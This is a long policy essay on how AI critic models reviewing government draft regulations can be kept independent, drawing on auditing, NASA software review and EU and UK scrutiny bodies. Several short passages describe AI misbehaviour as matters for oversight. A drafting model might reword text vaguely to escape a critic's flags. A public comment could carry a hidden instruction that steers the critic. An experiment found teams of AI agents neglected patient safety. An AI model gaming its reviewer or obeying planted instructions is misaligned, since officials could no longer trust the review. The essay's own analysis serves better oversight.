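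A harder case is when the office corrects the draft after each run and stops once the critic finds no more faults. This is how a critic is meant to be used, but any remaining faults are ones the critic can't detect or ones the drafting model has learned to word in a way the critic accepts. For instance, if section 40 contradicts section 12, the drafting model might make section 40 so vague that the critic no longer flags the contradiction. The last clean report is therefore weak evidence that the regulation is sound. A different critic that had no part in the corrections could provide a better final check.

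### A trial of independent auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that independence rules can work comes from environmental audits. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit.

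The researchers worked with 473 factories and put 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the factories no longer paid them.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

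Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

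The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. For example, stopping factories from choosing their own auditors might have achieved little without the back-checks.

The first two changes have obvious equivalents for critic models, since someone outside the drafting office could choose the critic and pay for it. This should help if the office is tempted to pick a lenient critic. But the Gujarat auditors' problem was mostly dishonesty, as they could measure the smoke correctly and had a reason to write down a lower number. Changing who chooses and pays for a critic won't help if it shares the drafting model's outdated definition of "small firm", because it will still miss the error.

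Back-checks carry over better because they can catch faults the critic missed, whatever the reason it missed them. An office might pick 20 of the regulation's 200 pages at random and have staff review them thoroughly without seeing the critic's list. If the staff found two serious faults that the critic had missed, the whole document might contain around 20 such faults. That estimate would be very rough, but an official who had been told the draft was clean would want to know it. Tying the vendor's pay to these checks could also encourage it to improve the critic, though it might then focus on the faults staff tend to look for.

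### Rotation and other services

Other independence rules have weaker evidence behind them. Large listed companies in the European Union must change audit firms periodically, usually after ten years, in case the auditor has become too comfortable. Italy has required rotation since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* that newly appointed auditors in Italy spent about 17% more hours than usual on the first year's audit. Even so, the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's tenure, probably because new auditors know less about the company.

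South Korea introduced mandatory audit firm rotation in 2006 and later dropped it. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) found no significant improvement in quality, while audit hours and fees rose.

Replacing the lead partner has looked more promising than replacing the whole firm. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014, *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*) used Chinese records of auditors' corrections to companies' draft accounts, and found more corrections in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The new partner looks at the accounts afresh, and the old one may be more careful knowing that a successor will soon see the work. The firm keeps its files and most of its staff, so it loses less knowledge.

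An office that rotates critics should lose less expertise than a company that rotates audit firms. A critic can reread the statute and the whole file for each draft, and it usually hasn't built up years of experience with the office, though staff may have to rewrite the instructions for a new one. A new critic could also catch faults that drafting staff have learned to get past the old one. The main danger is that the new critic is worse. An office could check for this by running both on a few drafts before switching, which is much cheaper than paying two audit firms for the same year.

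The US also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. The closest equivalent here would be a ban on buying the drafting model and the critic from the same vendor. Research on audit services, much of it using data from before Congress tightened the ban in 2002, gives limited support to the idea:

- Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more other services from their auditor.
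- DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors with larger fees for other services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.
- Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, found no consistent link between fees for financial systems design and later corrections to the accounts. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections.

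None of these studies was an experiment, and companies that buy many services from their auditor differ from those that don't. The tax result may mean that auditors learn useful things from tax work, in which case they would lose some expertise if that work were banned. The loss should be smaller for critics, because an office can give another vendor's critic the same statutes, data and comments that the drafting model had. So the audit research doesn't strongly support banning critics from the drafting model's vendor, nor does it show that such a ban would do much harm.

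### What outside evaluators of AI companies negotiated

Human reviewers can bargain over their independence, and AI companies' outside evaluators did so in public during October and November 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto the six evaluators' conclusions. The company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators, including the research groups Transluce and Apollo Research.

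Transluce and Apollo had different terms for what OpenAI could keep out of a report and what the evaluators could disclose about the omissions. Transluce's terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's come from a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can disclose |
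|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether important findings depended on the redacted material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Information from employees also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | How redactions and refused confirmations limited its conclusions |

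METR's first results show that a reviewer can publish disagreements when the company under review has no veto, but that redactions can still withhold the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it was able to publish that disagreement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers learned METR's conclusions but could check only part of the basis for them.

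GAO would probably see threats to independence in several of these terms. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on its premises and decides on their requests for more access. It has legitimate security reasons for this, but GAO counts outside interference in the assignment of auditors, or in the scope of their work, as undue influence. Money is less of a problem. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and office space, and METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models (*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*).

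Personal ties are harder to remove. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the commentator SE Gyges argues that METR would probably fail an accountant's independence test, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. A critic model has no social ties to the drafting office, but the office can cancel it even more easily than Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority.

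Ajeya Cotra raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that talk of "auditing" AI risk is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring it, and that the evidence should be public so that others can judge it. The objection also applies to critics. Financial auditors can compare accounts with detailed accounting standards. A critic can check a regulation's citations and sums in a similar way, but no comparable standard exists for whether the regulation has answered a public comment adequately. An independent critic's opinion on that question shouldn't count for much unless the official can see the comment, the reply and the critic's reasons.

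One of Transluce's terms would suit government offices. OpenAI can request redactions in the public report, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. An agency may likewise have good reasons to withhold some of a critic's findings from the public, for instance if they reveal a company's trade secrets or a weakness in a security rule, but it has no such reason to withhold them from the official who is about to sign the draft.

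The evaluators could also have refused to work on bad terms, and they can tell the public when a company holds something back. A critic model can do neither in practice. If the office deletes six findings, the official will find out only if the system keeps a record that the office can't edit, or if somebody outside the office also receives the list of findings.

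## Should the office that writes the draft also run the critic?

The office that writes a draft should be free to run a critic while it works, but a different office should control the review that the approving official relies on. Otherwise the drafting office can delete findings it dislikes, or word the critic's instructions so that those findings never appear. The usual remedy is separation of duties, which means that no one person or office both performs and approves a sensitive act. Rules on public money, computer security and spacecraft software all apply this principle in some form, though they were not written with AI critics of official drafts in mind.

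### Dividing a job between people

Since the start of fiscal year 2026, US federal agencies have followed the current edition of GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. It tells managers to identify incompatible duties and give them to different people. When handling money, for example, managers consider separating the authority to spend, custody of the funds and the accounting. In computer systems, no one person should control every critical stage of a process.

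Separating duties is mainly meant to prevent fraud, waste and abuse, including by managers who bypass the controls. GAO accepts that separation cannot rule this out, because employees can collude. If an organisation has too few staff to divide the work, its managers must design another control. The Green Book doesn't bind a city like Kingsland, but the same reasoning would apply there. A city manager with no second office to run the critic could still have its unedited findings sent directly to the council.

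GAO prefers controls that prevent a bad result to ones that detect it afterwards. A critic's review is preventive only if it finishes before the official signs and can still change the text. If the official signs regardless, the review only records the faults in a regulation that is already law.

Federal computer systems have a more specific rule, control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST. It requires an organisation to list the duties that need separating and set access permissions to match. One of NIST's examples is that staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit functions.

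It is safer to limit the drafting office's permissions than to send a memo asking it not to change the critic's instructions, because a memo depends on good behaviour. The office's accounts should let it submit a draft and read the findings, but not edit the instructions or delete anything. Whoever configures the critic should also have no control over the log of its runs.

NIST deals with differences between vendors in another control, AC-4(27), which covers systems that filter files passing between networks with different security rules. It calls for independent filters built on different code, such as image libraries from two vendors. A critic from another vendor would meet a requirement like AC-4(27) but fail AC-5 completely.

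The EU's AI Act requires a two-person check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The current text is in paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule has not yet taken effect, because an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for this class of system to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

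The two people may come from the same office. Under *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, they may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. If an agency copied this rule for its drafts, two members of the drafting office could comply by each clicking "confirmed" beside the critic's findings. That would offer some protection against one person's carelessness, but very little against the pressure of a deadline the whole office shares.

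### How NASA separates the people who check its software

Engineers have a fuller account of independence, because a fault in spacecraft software can kill a crew. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), a separate team checks that software matches its specification and does what its users need. NASA's procedures draw on IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for this work, and the agency names three kinds of independence as essential. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) defines them:

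- Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem, without influence from the developers. They also use their own tools where they can.
- Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to an organisation outside the one developing the software. They decide which parts to examine, how to examine them, when to do it within the overall schedule, and which problems to pursue.
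- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the reviewers' budget, so they cannot cut it off or use it to apply pressure.

Buying a critic from another developer provides only part of the first kind of independence. Reviewers must also form their own view of the problem. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) has them record it in a "technical reference" that describes what the system is for and the conditions in which it will operate, and they keep this up to date throughout the project. For the 200-page regulation, the reviewing office would collect the statute and the public comments itself and list what the rule has to do before its critic sees the draft. This might help its critic catch omissions, which the critics in Song's experiment mostly missed.

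An agency with only one approved model can't give its reviewers a separate tool. Software teams often have the same problem with expensive simulators, and the National Research Council recommends extra tests of the shared tool so that a flaw in it doesn't hide errors. The agency could do this by planting errors in documents and recording which kinds the model misses.

NASA also requires reviewers to track every issue until it is closed, and a second reviewer to check the most serious ones before they go to the project, which should reduce false alarms. At each stage, the review team recommends whether the project should proceed. According to the National Research Council, reviews work best when reviewers report to the developers and to the managers above them at the same time, so that neither group can edit the findings before the other sees them.

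Most NASA projects don't get a fully independent review. An older edition of the agency's handbook, *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, requires one for crewed missions, projects costing over $1 billion, those with significant radioactive material, and some smaller but important ones. The review is funded and managed from outside the project. If NASA's central programme can't afford to review a qualifying project, the project has to pay for a review itself or apply for a waiver. The agency's head of safety has the final say on waivers.

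### Standing to change the result

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how much they might lose on their loans, and US regulators expect someone to challenge those models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the main guidance, a 2011 letter called SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The text attached to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of "effective challenge". People who challenge a model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get it changed.

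The new guidance is useful here only by analogy. It excludes generative and agentic AI, it is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But its third condition fills a gap in the rules on separation of duties. A fully separate reviewing office with an excellent critic might find that section 14 of the regulation exceeds the agency's legal powers, but the drafting office can ignore that finding if nobody in the reviewing office can hold up the signature.

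The regulators also hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. This counts against separation, since an honest drafting office with a strong critic may well find more faults than a separate office with a weak one. However, an official can easily see which office ran a review but not how rigorous it was, so the drafting office can reduce the rigour with little risk of being noticed.

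### Six powers over a critic

Together, these rules suggest asking who holds each of six powers. The last column gives one way to keep the drafting office from holding each power alone.

| Power | How a drafting office could misuse it | Who could hold it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | It picks the critic that complains least about its drafts | The reviewing office, after testing several critics |
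| Writing the instructions | It confines the critic to minor points | The reviewing office, with background from the drafters |
| Picking the source documents | It supplies its own summary of the public comments | The reviewing office, which obtains the originals |
| Seeing the unedited findings | It removes the awkward ones | The drafters, reviewers and approving official, all at the same time |
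| Closing a finding | It marks a fault as "resolved" and leaves the text alone | The reviewing office, with disputes going to the official |
| Delaying signature | It sends the draft up before anyone has checked the findings | A named reviewer, whom the official can overrule in writing |

Closing findings needs the most care, because many findings may be false and drafters often have good reasons to reject them. For example, the drafters may know that an odd definition comes from a court settlement that neither the critic nor the reviewing office has seen. Drafters should therefore be able to answer each finding and propose closing it, but the reviewing office should decide whether the answer is good enough.

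A drafting office that keeps just one of these powers can sometimes cancel the benefit of separating the rest. For example, a critic that receives only the drafters' summary of the comments can't report an objection they left out, even if the critic is excellent and its instructions are demanding.

### Blunting another vendor's critic

The critic's instructions alone can determine how independent its review is. Suppose the office drafts a 200-page regulation with GPT and has Claude review it under a separate contract. The draft contains 40 serious faults, ten in each of four groups: legal powers and definitions, replies to public comments, cost estimates, and contradictions or wrong citations. If the office gave Claude the original documents and asked it to list every error of law, fact or logic, Claude would find half the faults in each group, or 20 in all.

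The office adds four sentences to its instructions:

- "The general counsel has approved the legal authority and definitions, so do not comment on them." Claude reports none of the five faults it would have found there, leaving 15.
- "Judge the replies to comments against the attached summary." If the faults in the replies are all objections that the summary left out, another five findings disappear, leaving ten.
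- "Take the assumptions behind the cost estimates as given." Say four of the five cost faults lie in the assumptions. That leaves six.
- "Report only errors you are certain of." Claude drops two of the six as doubtful.

The official receives four findings instead of 20, and recall has fallen from 50% to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how instructions could affect recall much more than changing the model does. In Song's experiment, the best outside critic's recall was only about 13 percentage points higher than that of the drafting model in a fresh session. In the invented example, the instructions lowered recall by 40 points, so a fresh session of GPT with the original, open instruction would probably have been a better critic than Claude.

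None of the four sentences looks improper. The general counsel may really have approved the definitions, a summary saves time, and asking for certainty reduces false findings. The drafting office might write all of them without meaning to weaken the review. The office could then truthfully tell the official that another vendor's AI had reviewed the regulation and that staff had corrected every problem the AI found.

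To notice the problem, the official would need to see the instructions, and somebody with time to read them would have to explain what they excluded. A reviewing office could also run the critic twice, once with the drafters' instructions and once with its own standing set. If a serious fault appeared only in the second run, the drafters' wording might have caused the critic to miss it in the first, although some differences would be ordinary variation between runs.

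### Four offices that could run it

The critic could sit in the drafting office, in another office of the same agency, in a central government unit or in a body outside the executive. No study has compared these four options for AI critics, so the drawbacks below are rough expectations.

| Who runs the critic | Delay | Subject knowledge | Confidentiality | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting office | Hours | Best | Nobody new sees the draft | Very high, since the reviewers' manager wants the draft signed |
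| Another office in the agency | A day or two | Good | The draft stays in the agency | Moderate, since both offices answer to the same leadership |
| Central government unit | Days or weeks | General | Trade secrets and unannounced policy leave the agency | Low from the drafters, higher from the head of government |
| Body outside the executive | Weeks | Weakest | Hardest to protect | Lowest from the executive, but the body depends on whoever funds it |

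Letting the drafting office run the critic saves time, because the office can check every section as soon as it is written, when a correction takes minutes and nothing else depends on the mistake. The Air Force told the National Research Council that the further its software reviewers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive. Staff may also use a critic more freely if nobody else sees its complaints about a rough first version. But reviewers who sit with the developers and share their managers, an arrangement the council calls "embedded" independent verification and validation, risk unconsciously approving the group's mistakes. A draft checked by the office's own critic is therefore likely to be cleaner, but it still needs a separate final review.

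Moving the critic to another office can provide all three kinds of independence without sending the draft outside the agency. On the Trident submarine programme, one laboratory wrote the software and another checked it, and the National Research Council classed this as the most independent form of IV&V even though both laboratories belonged to the Navy. Independence depended on who controlled the reviewers' work and money. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but it was not financially independent because the programme supplied some of its money.

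An office of this kind has little protection from its agency's leadership. If the head of the agency has promised the regulation by Friday, the reviewers will know it as well as the drafters do. Some reviewers may also hope to work in the drafting office.

In some governments, a central unit already reviews human-written drafts. Because it receives documents from many agencies, it could test an AI critic by planting errors in hundreds of them, compare critics, and notice when one agency's instructions start producing suspiciously short lists of problems. Its staff also don't depend on the drafting agency for their careers. The arrangement resembles what the National Research Council calls "modified" IV&V, in which separate companies write and check the software but the same organisation funds and directs both. The central unit and the drafting agency both answer to the president or prime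 minister, who may want the regulation as much as the agency does. The unit might also use the critic's policy objections to impose the centre's preferences while presenting them as error corrections.

The delay in a central unit would come from people checking the findings, since the model may finish in minutes. A generalist who needed half an hour for each of 40 findings would take 20 hours, which is more than the official's two working days.

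A body outside the executive, such as an audit office that answers to the legislature, would appear the most independent. It could publish its findings, and a lawyer for the small firms subject to the regulation would have more reason to trust them. But sharing an unfinished regulation with an outside body risks a leak, which could expose companies' trade secrets or move share prices. In the United States, the Constitution would probably also prevent a body that answers to Congress from delaying an agency's signing of a regulation.

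Such a body could more usefully audit how offices run their critics than review every draft. Bank regulators generally expect internal auditors to evaluate whether a bank validates its models rigorously, not to repeat the validation. The outside body could likewise take a sample of regulations after publication and examine the critic's instructions, its runs, and the findings that reviewers closed. This would not delay any regulation, and much of the text would no longer be secret.

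For an ordinary regulation, another office in the agency seems best placed to do the final review, provided its budget and reporting line don't run through the drafting office. A central unit makes more sense when a mistake would have very serious consequences or when the head of the agency is pushing the draft through. NASA offers a reasonable precedent, since it reserves its fullest review for the largest and most dangerous projects.

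### Does a second office dilute responsibility?

Splitting the work may make everyone less careful. Drafting staff may check less because the reviewers will catch their mistakes, while the reviewers assume that the drafting staff know the law. An experiment with teams of AI agents suggests that this can happen, at least with AI, and that adding reviewers does not necessarily prevent it.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each made up of a project manager and eight programmers. In one task, they had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Of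 the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445.

Teams of agents tended to sacrifice patients' welfare, and their programs caught fewer sepsis cases than those of single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 36 for Opus 4.7, and about 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one and five points for two less capable models.

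Differences in behaviour found in the agents' records may explain why. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing cases, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Each stayed within its assigned part. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams, but this doesn't prove they caused it, because the researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them.

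Review did not reliably solve the problem. The team tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and sending everything to the manager. They also told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work either.

Naming one agent as safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the finished system and let it change any file. In another version, the manager first wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged across the models. The second task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation.

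| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with both | +31.8 | +8.5 |

On the sepsis task, naming a lead closed the whole gap between a team and a single agent. On the recommender task, the effect of the lead alone was too small to distinguish from zero, and even with both measures the team did worse than a single agent. The benefit of naming a lead therefore depends on the task, and it may not be the same for a regulation.

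The safety lead also breaks the rule on separation of duties, because one agent helped write the program, checked it and could rewrite anyone's part. A third task is a closer match for a reviewing office. Teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and Srinivasan and colleagues placed an independent ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, with explicit authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, these teams' proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. But another Claude model did the scoring, and most of the newer models had a smaller gap to close.

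All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, so the experiment can't show what a reviewer from another developer would add. It also measured how agents chose between conflicting goals, not whether they could find a wrong citation. Officials have careers and legal duties, which could make them either more careful than the agents or more inclined to blame someone else. Still, the results fit the bank regulators' view that a challenger needs the standing to change something.

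A second office therefore needs one named person who is responsible for the review and can hold the draft until the reviewers have dealt with its serious findings. Like the critic, that person should leave any rewriting to the drafting staff. The drafting office remains responsible for every error in the draft, including those the critic misses. If the approving official signs the draft while a finding is still open, the record of that decision should include the official's name and reasons. NASA's safety advisers made a similar recommendation in 2012, that an accountable individual formally accept and document the risk when a project could not afford a required software review.

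## What have separate reviewers achieved where people write the drafts?

Separate reviewers have got many weak drafts corrected, but there is little sign that drafters write better first versions because they expect a review. No AI critic run by a separate office has a long record, so the evidence comes from human reviewers. The closest comparisons are the official bodies that check the analysis behind new laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom.

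A review can reduce faults in two ways. The reviewer finds some, and the drafters may make fewer because they know someone will look. If a draft would contain D<sub>0</sub> serious faults with no review and D<sub>1</sub> when the drafters expect one, and the review gets a share r of those corrected, then

$$\text{total reduction in faults} = (D_0 - D_1) + r D_1$$

The first term is the drafters' extra care and the second is the reviewer's work. Suppose the 200-page regulation would contain 40 serious faults with no review. Staff who expect a review might cut that to 32, and a reviewer who gets half of them corrected would leave 16. But staff might instead relax and let 48 faults through, and the same reviewer would then leave 24. The reviewer gets 24 faults corrected in the second case and only 16 in the first, so a count of corrections would make the review look more useful when the final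 regulation is worse.

### The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board

When the European Commission proposes a major law, it normally publishes an impact assessment, which describes the problem, the options for solving it, and their costs and benefits. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which the Commission set up in 2015, reviews the drafts. According to the European Commission's *What it does*, the board has nine full-time members: a director-general as chair, four other senior officials and four outside experts. They serve for three years and have no other policy work. They judge the evidence and the logic but have no say over the political aim.

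The members all read the draft, send the department a list of weaknesses and question its staff for about an hour. The proposal can go ahead after a positive opinion, or after a "positive with reservations" once the department has made certain corrections. After a negative opinion, the department must revise the assessment and submit it again. If the Board rejects it twice, only a vice-president of the Commission can put the proposal to the commissioners.

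The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *RSB Annual Report 2023* (2024) gives the number of rejections each year:

| Year | Draft assessments | Rejected at first submission | Rejected again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 | 25 (42%) | 2 |
| 2017 | 53 | 23 (43%) | 1 |
| 2018 | 76 | 21 (28%) | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | 41 | 19 (46%) | 1 |
| 2021 | 83 | 31 (37%) | 4 |
| 2022 | 70 | 24 (34%) | 0 |
| 2023 | 50 | 21 (42%) | 0 (some not yet resubmitted) |

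Over the eight years, the Board rejected 165 of 434 first submissions, or 38%. The rejection rate was the same in 2023 as in 2016, though I would expect it to have fallen if departments had learned to take more care. The drafts may still have improved, because the standard may have risen as the Board had to check for more things, including, from 2023, effects on competitiveness.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Annual Report 2020* attributes that year's high rejection rate partly to political deadlines. Some assessments arrived with key parts missing, which led almost automatically to rejection. Departments may have run out of time, but a department that knows it will get a second chance also has less reason to finish the first version.

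Drafters had a motive to leave in many of the faults in 2020. Some assessments offered no serious alternative to the option the department already preferred. In others, the scores used to compare the options did not match the analysis and tended to favour the preferred one.

### What happened to the rejected drafts

Of the 19 assessments the Board rejected in 2020, departments resubmitted 15 within the year, and 14 of those passed, 12 with reservations. The descriptive parts, such as the context and the definition of the problem, had improved most. The analysis of impacts and the evidence from consultations were harder to improve. Staff can rewrite a muddled description in a few days, but they often can't collect new data before the deadline. The Board worried that some departments had resubmitted quickly instead of doing more analysis.

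This problem could easily be worse when a model writes the drafts. If a critic reports that the cost estimates lack evidence, the drafting model can write a more convincing paragraph in seconds without adding any evidence. The official would need to know what, if anything, had changed besides the wording.

The drafts the Board rejected improved more than the others, according to the Board's scores. But the Board was scoring drafts revised on its own advice, and drafts that score unusually badly the first time tend to score better the second time anyway.

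A check from outside the Commission is more useful. *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* (Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 143 published assessments for the European Parliament's research service. The Board had rejected 61 of them (43%) at first submission. When these were resubmitted, it passed 10 outright, passed 46 with reservations and rejected five again.

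The Commission went ahead with all five proposals. It improved the assessment for the equal pay proposal and sent the Board a third version, which passed. For the proposals on violence against women and on companies' duty to check for harm in their supply chains, it left each rejected assessment unchanged and attached a new document answering the criticisms. The Board can therefore delay a proposal and make the Commission explain itself in public, but it can't stop one.

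Anglmayer and colleagues also compared the final assessments with the Board's comments:

| Did the final assessment take up the comments? | Number of assessments | Average quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62 | 3.7 |
| Partly | 79 | 3.3 |
| No | 2 | 2.7 |

Following the Board's advice probably helped, but these scores are weak evidence that it did. The same unit judged both the uptake of the advice and the quality of the assessments, and a department with more time and better analysts would probably do well on both. Danciu, Martens and Marneffe also found that the academic literature, the EU institutions' own reviews and the Board's opinions interpret the quality of an assessment in different ways.

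Published assessments scored 3.5 on average, up from 3.1 in the parliament's previous term. Anglmayer and colleagues think that informal coaching by the Board after its final opinion contributed to the rise, but outsiders can't check this because the Commission publishes no record of the coaching.

Reviewers seem to improve drafts more when they can require a second review. The European Court of Auditors' *Law-making in the European Union after almost 20 years of Better Regulation* (2020) found that assessments that passed with reservations were less likely to improve than ones that had to come back. Rejected drafts also had more room to improve, which could explain some of the difference. But Anglmayer and colleagues also found that departments seemed to follow up less thoroughly after a pass with reservations, even though the corrections needed were often large. If an official signs a regulation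 on condition that staff fix the critic's remaining findings, some will probably stay unfixed unless somebody checks.

### Doubts about the Board's own independence

Five of the Board's nine members are Commission officials, who review the work of other Commission officials. When the Commission asked for views on the Board's impartiality, the replies were evenly split, and some critics pointed to this majority of insiders.

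Others worry about influence from business. A study for the campaign group LobbyControl (2023) suggested that the Board may be biased towards large industries, citing the supply-chain law that the Board had rejected twice. The European Commission disputes the study's findings and describes the Board as an internal quality control that applies published guidelines.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the composition of the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, from September 2024, reports that the Ombudsman's staff inspected the Board's contacts with lobbyists over one proposal and found no objective evidence of undue influence. The Ombudsman still advised members to stop meeting individual lobbyists, because such meetings could make the public doubt their independence. One member had also served for more than six years under two successive contracts, despite the limit of three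 years plus one.

Lobbyists can't socialize with a critic model, but they can reach it through the public comments it reads on a regulation. A company could write its comment to steer the critic, for example by hiding an instruction in the text. Moving the critic to another office would not prevent this.

### The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee

The United States has a more powerful reviewer than Britain. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews significant draft rules from most agencies and can send them back. But it doesn't publish a pass or fail rating for each agency's analysis, and the changes it asks for may reflect the president's priorities as much as errors in the draft. The British record makes it easier to see whether drafts improved.

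The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee consists of eight independent experts, and the Department for Business and Trade sponsors it (Regulatory Policy Committee's *Membership*). It rates departments' assessments of new regulations as fit for purpose or not. If a first submission fails and there is still time, the committee sends the department a notice of its concerns, and the department can revise and resubmit. The committee is advisory, so a "not fit for purpose" rating doesn't block a regulation.

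In *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026), the committee reported on 122 assessments since 2023. Of these, 70% were fit for purpose at first submission and 95% were after the committee's review. About 34 received a notice, and roughly 30 of those later passed. This is good evidence that reviewers find faults and departments correct them, but it has the same weakness as the Board's scores, because the committee graded both versions.

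The evidence on drafters' care is much less encouraging. Departments knew throughout that the committee would publish its ratings, yet the share of assessments that were fit for purpose at first submission fell from 82% in 2020–21 to 59% in 2023–24 (Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes Corporate Report for 2023-24* (2024)). A longer comparison in *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) sets assessments from before April 2022 against those since April 2024:

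| Part of the assessment | Good or satisfactory before April 2022 | Good or satisfactory since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for acting, and options | 84% | 71% |
| Costs and benefits | 90% | 76% |
| Wider impacts | 75% | 59% |
| Plans for monitoring and evaluation | 63% | 71% |

The decline might have been steeper without the committee, and there are no unreviewed departments to compare. The government also changed its framework for these assessments in 2023. Still, the prospect of a public failing grade was clearly not enough to keep standards up. In Sweden, the share of impact assessments that reviewers found acceptable also fell, to 41% in 2025 after several years at around 60% (Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026)).

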